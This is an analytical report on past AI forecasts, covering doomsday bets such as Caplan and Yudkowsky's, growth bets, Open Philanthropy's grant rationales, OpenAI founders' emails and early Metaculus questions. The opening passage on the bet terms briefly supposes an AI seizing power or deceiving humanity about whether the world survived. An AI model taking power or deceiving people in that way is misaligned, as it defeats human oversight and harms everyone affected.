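These terms, which Caplan published in Yudkowsky's wording, are much tighter than those of 2008. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would owe him $200 even if an AI had seized power and left a few thousand people alive. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but not if the world ends because somebody built an AI, thinking it was a great idea, and turned it loose. The world counts as having survived if it appears to have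 survived, even if someone claims that we are in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving us. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir only if that person inherits more than $200 from him.

To see what the bet reveals, let *p* be the probability that a pessimist gives to the world ending in time, and let *r* be the real interest rate at which they weigh money in 2030 against money in 2017. A payment of $200 in 13 years is worth 200/(1 + *r*)¹³ now, and the pessimist expects to make it with probability 1 − *p*. If they care only about the money, they gain when

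100 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 200/(1 + *r*)¹³, which rearranges to *p* ≥ 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

At an interest rate of zero, the pessimist needs to believe doom is at least 50% likely for the bet to be worth taking. The threshold is about 35% at a rate of 2% and 17% at 4%. At 5.5% it falls to zero, so even somebody who thinks AI is perfectly safe would break even by taking Yudkowsky's side.

People have misread even the simplest bet of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in Yudkowsky's later discussions with Christiano, inferred from the bet that he thought doom by 2030 was more than two-thirds likely. She had read $100 against $200 as odds of 2 to 1, but Yudkowsky keeps $100 if he is right and loses a net $100 if he is wrong, which is an even bet before interest. Cotra accepted the correction. Yudkowsky complained that several careful readers had missed the mistake, and that people's errors about him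 tended to make him look more extreme than he was.

The bet shows even less about Caplan. Let *d* be his probability that the world ends, and *c* the chance that he gets paid if it doesn't. He gains when

*d* ≤ 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/(2*c*).

With an interest rate of 2% and guaranteed payment, Caplan's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of doom below 35%. If the chance of payment is only 80%, the threshold falls to 19%. If the chance of payment is about 65%, the bet isn't worth taking even for someone who is sure the world will survive. So a person who thought there was a one-in-three chance that everybody would be dead by 2030 could have made the same bet as Caplan, as long as they trusted Yudkowsky to pay.

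Caplan's real estimate was obviously far lower, but we know this from what he wrote, not from the odds. He called the wager "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", since at that rate he could double his money without betting. He thought such rates highly unlikely, yet "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Although the terms name AI, the payout depends on whether the world ends from any cause. Caplan would also have accepted the same odds on that broader bet, because he can't collect if Yudkowsky is dead, and Yudkowsky won't have to pay if a nuclear war or an asteroid kills everyone.

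Caplan's confidence about interest rates was reasonable. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish report that real rates in their data never exceeded 5%. They argue that rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, because people who expect to be rich or dead soon have less reason to save. In their baseline model, certainty that growth will jump from 2% to 30% a year raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. On this view, low rates suggest that investors share Caplan's opinion.

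Yudkowsky replied that low rates do not show this about extinction. Traders move prices early because they expect to profit once everyone else sees they were right, but they can't collect that profit if everyone dies. An ordinary bet on extinction has the same problem. Caplan got around it by paying Yudkowsky in advance, but bond traders have no one who will do that for them.

### What people wrote under the announcement

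Yudkowsky explained in a comment on 17 January, as the first readers were responding, that the idea for the bet had begun as a joke. He had just lost two bets, on the Go match and the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability". The terms included the joke by requiring Caplan to announce that this was what Yudkowsky was doing, but someone who read only the terms could still take the bet for a serious forecast backed with Yudkowsky's own money.

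He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but he thought readers might draw some conclusion from the date. When he imagined what he could get from Caplan's winning streak, his gut feeling was that survival until 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask".

If people are still alive in 2030, critics will surely quote the bet as a failed prophecy by Yudkowsky, and his defenders will answer with the disclaimer. The disclaimer deserves weight because he wrote it 13 years before the deadline, so he can't have invented it to excuse a loss. His remark about his gut feeling deserves some weight too, since he evidently considered doom by 2030 a real possibility, but nobody can derive a probability from it. His 2016 comments on timelines are a better guide. He said that nobody had good knowledge of the date but that, judging by his own behaviour,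 he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, which runs from 2024 to 2056.

Other readers found problems that would have remained even if he had been entirely serious. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. This objection seriously undermines the formula above.

If the world ends, a pessimist repays neither a bank nor Caplan, so the chance of doom doesn't affect which is the better way to borrow. The bet is better only if the bank charges more than 5.5% above inflation. A $100 loan at 6% comes to $213 after 13 years, while Yudkowsky's debt to Caplan would come to $259 with inflation at 2%. Somebody who could borrow at 6% would therefore have done better with the bank loan, however sure they were that the world would end.

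Sumner thought the bet made sense only as a way for two prominent people to go on record. A LessWrong reader later emailed Caplan about the loan problem, and Caplan reportedly replied that he already knew about it and that these were the best odds he could get.

Ted Sanders thought the main uncertainty was whether both parties, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it. A reader called Sam suspected that the risk of Yudkowsky not paying was related to his beliefs. Someone who really expects the world to end by 2030 has little reason to keep money for a debt due that year, so a sincere pessimist is less likely to pay. Silas Barta mocked the stakes, which were trivial compared with what either man would earn over 13 years. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky plainly wanted to lose, which makes it nearly impossible to infer his beliefs from his choice.

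In the same thread, Sumner wrote that he didn't expect the world to end "until sometime in the early 2040s". One reader seemed to take this literally, and a few hours later another was "pretty sure Scott was joking". Sumner had meanwhile said that he agreed the threat was real. His remark about the 2040s is probably worthless as evidence of what he believed, though out of context it could be mistaken for a precise forecast of doom by a well-known economist.

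### Larger stakes and shorter deadlines

No other pessimist offered Caplan the same bet until 2026. By then two other people had made a much larger prepaid bet. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to favour animal welfare over AI safety, paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In return Greg Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo set out the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024).

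Colbourn thought human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. He wanted PauseAI to spend the money on preventing the disaster, and thought it would do far more good in 2024 than twice as much would in 2028.

Grilo published his side of the calculation, which hardly any bettors do. He assumed that he could otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, or about 20% over the length of the bet. Full repayment would double his money, so to match that return he needed to receive, on average, at least 60% of the full repayment. He could therefore have taken the bet while believing there was a 40% chance of extinction, if he was sure of being paid otherwise. His stated estimate was one in ten million per year, which over the length of the bet is about a million times lower than 40%.

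Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he also bet against Colbourn in 2026, paying $250 against $500, adjusted for inflation, with the same 2030 deadline he had agreed with Yudkowsky. The premium is the same as in 2017, but the shorter period makes the bet much more expensive for the pessimist.

| Prepaid bet | Length | Yearly real return to the optimist if repaid | Lowest chance of doom at which the pessimist gains, at 2% interest |
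|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNuts and Yudkowsky, 2012 | 100 years | 0.7% | None needed |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3 years 8 months | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | Under 4 years | Over 19% | At least 46% |

Few people can count on a real return of 20% a year, so interest explains Colbourn's bets much less well than it explains Yudkowsky's. It may still explain part of Colbourn's, because he told Grilo's readers that he expected his high-risk investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double if the world survived. One reader had already observed that someone in that position is betting on high returns to capital and "not really on doom".

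Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan, and that he was betting mainly to signal how seriously he took the danger. That motive weakens the bet as evidence of his probabilities, since a campaigner may be willing to pay for publicity. His comments are more useful evidence, because in them he put the chance of doom at "maybe 60%" overall and the chance of getting past the next five years at about 50%.

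Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their view seriously. Colbourn's experience suggests that they don't because lenders want income or collateral. Someone who gives doom a 60% chance also has a reason not to borrow massively, since by their own estimate there is a 40% chance they will have to live with the debts.

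Colbourn offered to bet as much as $250,000 but struggled to find a way to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. Locking up the money would protect the optimist, but it would make the bet pointless for the pessimist, who would have to set aside twice what they received and, if they were right, would never get it back. He settled for relying on his reputation. He had also hoped to bet against somebody who dismissed the danger altogether, but the offers came from people who broadly shared his values and trusted him.

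### Betting on growth instead

Other bettors avoided the problem by choosing an outcome that leaves both sides alive. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes such a bet between Matthew Barnett, who thought there was a decent chance that AI would greatly speed up economic growth by 2043, and Ted Sanders, who thought the chance was very small. Barnett can win if the world's real output or energy consumption in any year before then exceeds its previous peak by 30%. Caplan wanted to bet against Barnett on the same theme, although he admitted that Barnett seemed likely to beat him in an earlier bet about AI. Caplan's perfect betting record, which had inspired Yudkowsky's joke, was at risk because AI had improved faster than he expected.

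In August 2026, MacAskill's and Moll's sides agreed to the largest growth bet, at 4 to 1 against American output per person growing by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, includes the reaction "Wow!" The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* are meant to prevent several ways of winning on a technicality. Output must beat its previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If a qualifying quarter appears in 2030, the losers pay then rather than in 2034.

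Nobody pays in advance, and the eventual payments rise with consumer prices, so interest rates barely affect the calculation. The odds imply a probability of 20%, which needs only a small correction because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. If a 15% rise in income reduces the value of an extra dollar in proportion, MacAskill's side needs a probability of about 22%. No money is held in escrow, so Andrew Ho has only promised to pay the $200,000 he has at stake.

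MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, which suggests that he doesn't regard explosive growth as proof that AI is safe. The bet can't test that concern, because neither side would pay if AI killed everyone in 2029 before growth took off. The 20% therefore applies only to futures in which someone survives to settle the bet. Someone optimistic about AI's dangers could take MacAskill's side, and a pessimist who expected extinction without a boom could take Moll's.

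## Grant rationales, 2015 to 2019

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to the non-profit OpenAI and published its reasons. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, advised Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on how to give away their fortune. The grant was very large for work on AI risk. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

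Published grant rationales were written at the time, but it can be hard to tell whose beliefs they record. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, described how grants were approved in a talk whose transcript GiveWell (2017) published. A programme officer proposed each grant, and Karnofsky and Cari Tuna gave final approval. Internal write-ups covered what the grant would achieve and with what probability. For about half of an officer's spending, Karnofsky and Tuna expected to be convinced by the case. For another 40% they only had to see how they might come to agree, and the last 10% could go to grants that made no sense to them.

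The public explanations are even less direct evidence of what the grants' investigators thought. For the OpenAI and MIRI grants, someone other than the investigator wrote the explanation, and the grantee's staff read it before publication. Grantees presumably prefer favorable descriptions of themselves, so criticism that remained after this review deserves more weight than praise.

### What a budget can reveal

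A bettor gains by being right, whereas a funder wants its money to do good and may care far more about some futures than others. Karnofsky called his approach "hits-based giving", meaning that it was acceptable for nine grants in ten to achieve nothing if the tenth achieved enough.

Suppose a funder gives a probability *p* of 10% to transformative AI arriving within 20 years. It also thinks that work on the dangers would matter *V* = 20 times as much in that case, perhaps because so few other people would have had time to prepare. It spends a share *x* of its budget on work suited to an early arrival and the rest on work suited to a later one. If every doubling of spending on either does the same amount of extra good, the funder should maximise

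*pV* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *pV*/(*pV* + 1 − *p*) = 2/2.9 ≈ 69%.

So the funder spends more than two-thirds of its money on a future it gives a 10% chance. If each extra dollar did as much good as the last, it would spend everything on that future. In either case, its median date for transformative AI is more than 20 years away.

We can't infer a funder's probability for the early scenario from its budget without knowing *V*. A funder that spends 69% of its budget on that scenario could give it a 1% chance and value it 220 times as highly, a 10% chance and 20 times, or a 50% chance and 2.2 times.

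### At least 10% by 2036

Open Philanthropy did publish a probability. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

- It can do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that eventually drives such a change.
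- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It takes the form of surveillance, weapons or another AI-based technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. He considered that view moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. His figure is a minimum, unlike the crowd forecasts that Metaculus had begun to collect, so people who quote it as "10% by 2036" are wrongly treating it as his estimate. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that transformative AI was also "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

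Karnofsky acknowledged the limits of his evidence. In the best available survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2024, but he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were all close friends of his. They and three others had been listing the problems that AI still had to solve, and their combined opinions supported a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky also asked to speak to 35 AI researchers he didn't know well, and spoke to 25. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, but a few prominent people whom he thought might be very sceptical had declined to talk.

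Karnofsky's reasoning has held up well. He thought it was an open question whether AI would need many specialised insights or only a few general ones. He saw a real possibility that deep learning, with perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough to outperform people in many fields. Language models have since made a lot of progress towards that. He also worried that progress might slow dramatically if unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, proved very difficult. Developers later built language models largely by that method.

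The forecast is harder to score. Ten of the 20 years have passed, and AI hasn't yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, though it is much closer to doing scientists' work than it was in 2016. A forecast of at least 10% would be consistent with either outcome in 2036. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) explained that most readers had underestimated how large a change the term implied, but also that the change only had to be more or less "locked in" by 2036, as he thought the industrial revolution may have been by 1810. Judges may therefore have to decide whether a change that hasn't happened yet has become inevitable.

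### Who expected a catastrophe

Open Philanthropy became a leading funder of work on AI risk, but Karnofsky wrote that he expected the consequences of AI progress to be positive "by and large", whether or not transformative AI came soon. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions. He also thought that government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably do more harm than good. He added that he could imagine changing his mind about accidents within a year or so.

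In this report's terms, Karnofsky was probably closer to an optimist than a pessimist in 2016. He favoured spending on the problem because he thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh the 10% discount.

### Learning from old forecasts

Many people told Open Philanthropy that AI researchers had a history of false alarms. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, checked the original sources and concluded that the hype had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers had exaggerated some of the most famous predictions (Muehlhauser 2016).

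The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. In 1970 Life magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky strongly denied having said it, and the article was careless, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

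Minsky later recalled that he had really agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of this earlier than 1981, so he left open whether Minsky remembered correctly. A 1972 survey is better evidence of what the field believed. Of 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

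Muehlhauser also asked himself whether he would have seen through the early optimism. He guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms would have persuaded him, but he wasn't confident, and Fischhoff's results suggest he was right to be careful. Karnofsky was harder on himself, and saw a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the overconfident forecasts. He still decided that the history gave little extra reason to distrust researchers in 2016, because the field had been fairly cautious since the 1970s. This conclusion was convenient for him, since he was about to make AI a priority, but the old forecasts do seem to support it.

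### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains why it gave $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, which had about 40 staff at the start of 2017. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. This partnership mattered more than the money, and Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges" on it.

Open Philanthropy's main forecast was that if transformative AI arrived "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)", OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. The phrase "sooner than expected" suggests that its median date for transformative AI was after 2037. If "fairly likely" meant 70%, and early arrival had the minimum 10% chance, Open Philanthropy was committed to only a 7% chance that both would happen.

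OpenAI has become extraordinarily important even though transformative AI, as Karnofsky defined it, has not yet arrived. The Associated Press reported in spring 2026 that the company was worth $852 billion (*Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, PBS). Strictly, nobody can score this conditional forecast until its condition is met, but it already looks very good.

Open Philanthropy also named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two companies that best combined top researchers, leading results and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It thought a third, Vicarious, might qualify but didn't know enough to be sure. Vicarious never became a leading developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still among the leading developers in December 2026, and their closest rival, Anthropic, did not exist in 2017.

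Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the opinions of its technical advisers. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections at the end of its explanation. They are a good reason to doubt that it judged OpenAI impartially, but they may also have helped it recognise OpenAI's potential before most people did.

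Open Philanthropy said it found it very hard to predict or plan for anything ten or more years away. It used this as an argument for the grant, since a board seat would be useful in many different futures, whereas a particular line of research might be useful in only one.

But it did not foresee that OpenAI would stop being a simple non-profit. It described OpenAI as a non-profit with plenty of other funding, and its questions for the three-year review covered OpenAI's influence, talent and values but not its legal structure. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped returns. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and in 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

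### Paying for research it doubted

The MIRI grants are the clearest evidence that a funder may support research it doubts. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. Advisers and eight outside academics had reviewed some of MIRI's best recent results, and one programme officer had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was equivalent to about one to three years of work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress.

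Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI anyway. It thought it might have misjudged the research. MIRI had also described the problem of giving AI the right values long before most people took it seriously, and MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also valued that MIRI thought differently from other groups, and noted that MIRI seemed to assign "an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents". This is evidence that Open Philanthropy and the pessimists it funded disagreed about the danger in 2016.

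The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's main research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came through deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to matter most in that same scenario. The MIRI grant therefore makes more sense as a hedge against transformative AI arriving later or through something other than deep learning.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) says that its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. But one outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and this gave Open Philanthropy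 more confidence that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), a committee chose the next grant, so that decision is even harder to attribute to any one person's beliefs.

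### The Long-Term Future Fund's write-ups

Smaller donors could give through the Long-Term Future Fund, whose members chose grants by voting and discussion. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) covers $875,150 in grants to 21 grantees. Oliver Habryka, a fund member, wrote 14 of the rationales, which readers found unusually detailed and open.

The member keenest on a grant usually wrote its rationale, so the write-ups probably make the fund as a whole look more enthusiastic than it was. They are better evidence of what Habryka thought than of what the fund as a whole thought.

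After explaining his reasons so candidly, Habryka had to defend them against many comments, some of them rude, and one reader warned that this would discourage anyone from writing such reports again. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), which records the next round, left some recommendations unexplained. In the fund's *April 2020* (2020), Habryka apologised for giving less detail, citing the pandemic and his declining enthusiasm for the fund. He didn't blame the comments. When a funder explains less, it leaves less evidence of its beliefs, which can seem to have changed when only its writing habits have.

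### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, later sued it. The case made many of the founders' emails public, and Habryka (2024) collected them on LessWrong in *OpenAI Email Archives*. OpenAI (2024) published more of them to defend itself. Readers can use the emails to compare what people at OpenAI said in public with what they wrote to each other.

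Private emails may be insincere, and lawyers and companies choose which ones to release. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accused Musk of selectively quoting the private notes of its president, Greg Brockman, and printed more of the surrounding text. The wording can also be uncertain. A reader of Habryka's collection noticed that one sentence about a "non-solicit agreement" differed between the court exhibit and OpenAI's website.

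When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement about openness, because OpenAI had since written that it expected to keep some technology private for safety reasons. A private email supports this judgment. As early as 2 January 2016, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk and the others that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime but that it would make sense to be "less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

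On 13 July 2017, four months after the grant, Brockman wrote that he, Sutskever and Musk agreed that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure for OpenAI. In September Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's link to OpenAI, reported that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan to become a for-profit and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Her report is third-hand, based on what OpenAI's Sam Altman had told her. If it's accurate, Open Philanthropy quickly learned of the change it had failed to foresee and tried to stop it.

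OpenAI's founders had much shorter timelines than the one Open Philanthropy published. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever wrote that in as little as four years, computers might be fast enough to offer "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years, which would be between 2023 and 2025. He and Brockman also made more specific forecasts, and the dates for most of these have now passed.

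| Written | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, June 2017 | OpenAI masters the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 | July 2017 | A month late |
| Sutskever, July 2017 | OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI | August 2017 | Missed |
| Sutskever, July 2017 | Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed, and still not true |
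| Sutskever, July 2017 | AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed, but true by 2026 |
| Sutskever, July 2017 | AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed; AI reached a winning standard years later |
| Sutskever, July 2017 | Convincing chatbots exist, but none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Arguable |
| Brockman, January 2018 | OpenAI solves safety, "at least in broad strokes" | January 2021 | Missed |
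| Brockman, January 2018 | AGI "can really happen" within ten years | January 2028 | Open |

Sutskever's predictions were usually far too early, though much of what he described eventually happened. The same email asked for more than eight times as many graphics chips, and Brockman was reporting what he could persuade potential donors and investors to believe, so both men had a reason to make AGI sound close. Brockman's forecast about safety is the most revealing, because he wrote "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and still expected his own company to have broadly solved the problem within three years.

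In an email of December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in execution and resources, and added that it needed billions of dollars a year. Critics like to quote the figure, and one of Habryka's readers concluded that Musk had dramatically underestimated the company. But Microsoft began investing in 2019, so OpenAI's resources changed and the forecast was never tested.

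An earlier email from Musk is too ambiguous to score. In February 2016 he wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" might not pass 50% in two to three years but would likely pass 10%. He could have meant the chance that DeepMind would succeed by 2019, or the chance people in 2019 would give it of ever succeeding.

The emails also show that OpenAI's leaders expected a different route to AGI from the one they later took. In 2017 and early 2018, Sutskever and Brockman put most of their hopes in self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing against each other in simulated worlds. Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now".

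## Early Metaculus questions about AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astronomer Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, which opened in 2015. Its users were publicly forecasting AI at the same time as OpenAI's founders were making private forecasts, some of which lawyers later chose to make public. Few people answered the site's early AI questions, but their probabilities are dated, and nobody picked them out afterwards to make a point.

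### How a question becomes a forecast

Metaculus explains in its general FAQ that any logged-in user can propose a question. Moderators choose the best ones and help to edit them, and an administrator later decides the outcome from the resolution criteria. The administrator marks a question ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions, so its track record leaves out some of the most disputed outcomes.

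A question's criteria can differ a lot from its title. The full title of Metaculus' *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score" comparable to that* (2017) refers to professional human translators, but the question was when a system would reach a BLEU score of 45. BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. According to the question's text, professionals would score about 50 and the best English–French system had reached 40.56. Forecasters were therefore predicting when machines would close about half the gap, so quoting only the title exaggerates what they expected. Somebody edited the criteria that summer, so earlier and later forecasts answer slightly different questions.

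Each forecast stands until its author changes or withdraws it. The community prediction is the median of the standing forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The site hides it at first so that the earliest users don't sway everyone else. If Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, the median is 60%. If Bailey then withdraws, the median falls to 50%, but the site still records 60% for the days before the withdrawal.

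From June 2017 to November 2024 the site also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with better records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100% to compensate for people's biases. On questions that resolved in 2021 the two methods were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the community. The community's plain median is better evidence of what people believed, even where it is less accurate, because the Metaculus Prediction partly reflects the site's corrections.

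The students who misremembered their forecasts about Nixon's trips had no way to notice their mistake. A Metaculus user can also misremember a forecast from 2017, but can't alter it after learning the outcome. Readers have to check the stored history to see earlier forecasts, because the number at the top of a question's page is only the last forecast.

Metaculus' *Will an AI successfully masquerade as human for 20 questions by 2017?* is a good example. The page displays a community prediction of 35% and the outcome "No", which makes it look as if users had doubted it all along. The page also gives the community's score, which is an average over the question's lifetime. A forecast that gives probability *p* to what really happens earns

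100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

so saying 50% earns nothing. A crowd that had stayed at 35% would have earned about +38. This one earned −19.4, which means that at some point it gave the AI a chance of at least 56%. These early users had expected more of chatbots than the final figure suggests.

There were also few forecasters. That question drew 177 in all. *How much participation in the "general AI challenge"?* (Anthony, 2017) asked how popular a new AI competition would be, and 39 people answered in five and a half months. Their combined forecast was 114, and the result was 13. Forecasters also didn't need to know about AI to take part, as a commenter points out in *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*. A Metaculus forecast from 2017 may therefore reflect the views of only a few dozen volunteers.

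### Parity before 2040

The best-known of the early questions, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), is still open. Anthony, presumably Anthony Aguirre, posted it on 1 December 2016. It describes an exam in which three expert interviewers put the same questions, over two hours, to a machine and three graduate students. The students study physics, mathematics and computer science at leading research universities, and the interviewers choose questions that favour the humans. Someone with no stake in the result marks the answers without knowing who gave them. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the students.

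One reader with a physics degree from such a university doubted that they would pass. But all four candidates sit the same exam, so each student also has to answer questions in the other two subjects, and a machine could come second in every subject and still get the highest total. It could also pass without being able to hold down a job, so "parity" here requires less than most definitions of human-level AI. However, the interviewers may use pictures, which models in 2026 still sometimes misread even when most people find them easy, so determined interviewers could use them to make the exam harder for a machine.

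The students may use the internet but may not consult other people. Anthony sensibly assumed that the machine being tested would not be available to them online, but the rule is now out of date because it doesn't stop them from asking a different AI. The question also depends on somebody holding the exam but doesn't specify who.

In autumn 2024, Anthony's question had 1,386 forecasters and a median forecast of 97.5%. By late November 2025, it had about 2,800 forecasters and a median of 96%. About half of them had therefore joined since autumn 2024, so the total doesn't show how many people were willing to make a forecast in 2016. The small fall in the median is odd, because AI improved a great deal over that year. Newcomers may have been more cautious, or users may have begun to doubt that anyone would run the exam.

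The 2024 median also doesn't show how much users disagreed. The mean was only 83.2%, so if the upper half of users gave 97.5% or more, the lower half must have averaged less than 69%. Some of the low forecasts may be old ones that users never updated.

Tamay's companion question, *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, asked whether the odds on the parity question would ever triple within two months. Odds here are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a rise from 60% to 81.8% or from 90% to 96.4% would count. The odds had to triple for both the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, according to the full text copied in Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*. Tamay's examples start at 60%, which suggests that the forecast was still well short of certainty when Tamay wrote them.

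In autumn 2024 Tamay's question was still open, and the 526 people who had answered it gave an 80% chance that the parity forecast's odds would triple within two months on both measures. Unless the administrators missed such a jump, the forecast had reached 97.5% without one. It seems not to have jumped this way when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, or when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Going from 60% to 97.5% multiplies the odds by 26, so if the two measures moved together, a rise of that size must have taken more than four months. Metaculus then retired one of the two measures, which may make Tamay's question hard to settle.

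Forecasts on other AGI questions around 2020 did not move steadily in one direction. A reader of *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction* noted that the median date on one of them moved from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. In between, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported that forecasters expected AGI between 2035 and 2040. Another reader warned that the first question required only four tasks that AI could already almost do. Conflicting memories of whether Metaculus forecasters expected AGI well before 2040 could both be accurate, if they come from different months.

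### What early accuracy earns

The parity question accepts forecasts until 1 January 2035, a little over 18 years after it opened, and its scheduled resolution is in 2040. This leaves users with little reason to think hard about it early on. Metaculus averages each user's score over the whole period. If the answer is yes, a user who gave 90% throughout the first year instead of 60% will gain

(84.8 − 26.3)/18.1 ≈ 3.2 points,

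on a scale where a perfect forecast earns 100. The user may have to wait until 2040 to get them. The same improvement on a question that opens and closes within a month would be worth the full 58.5 points straight away.

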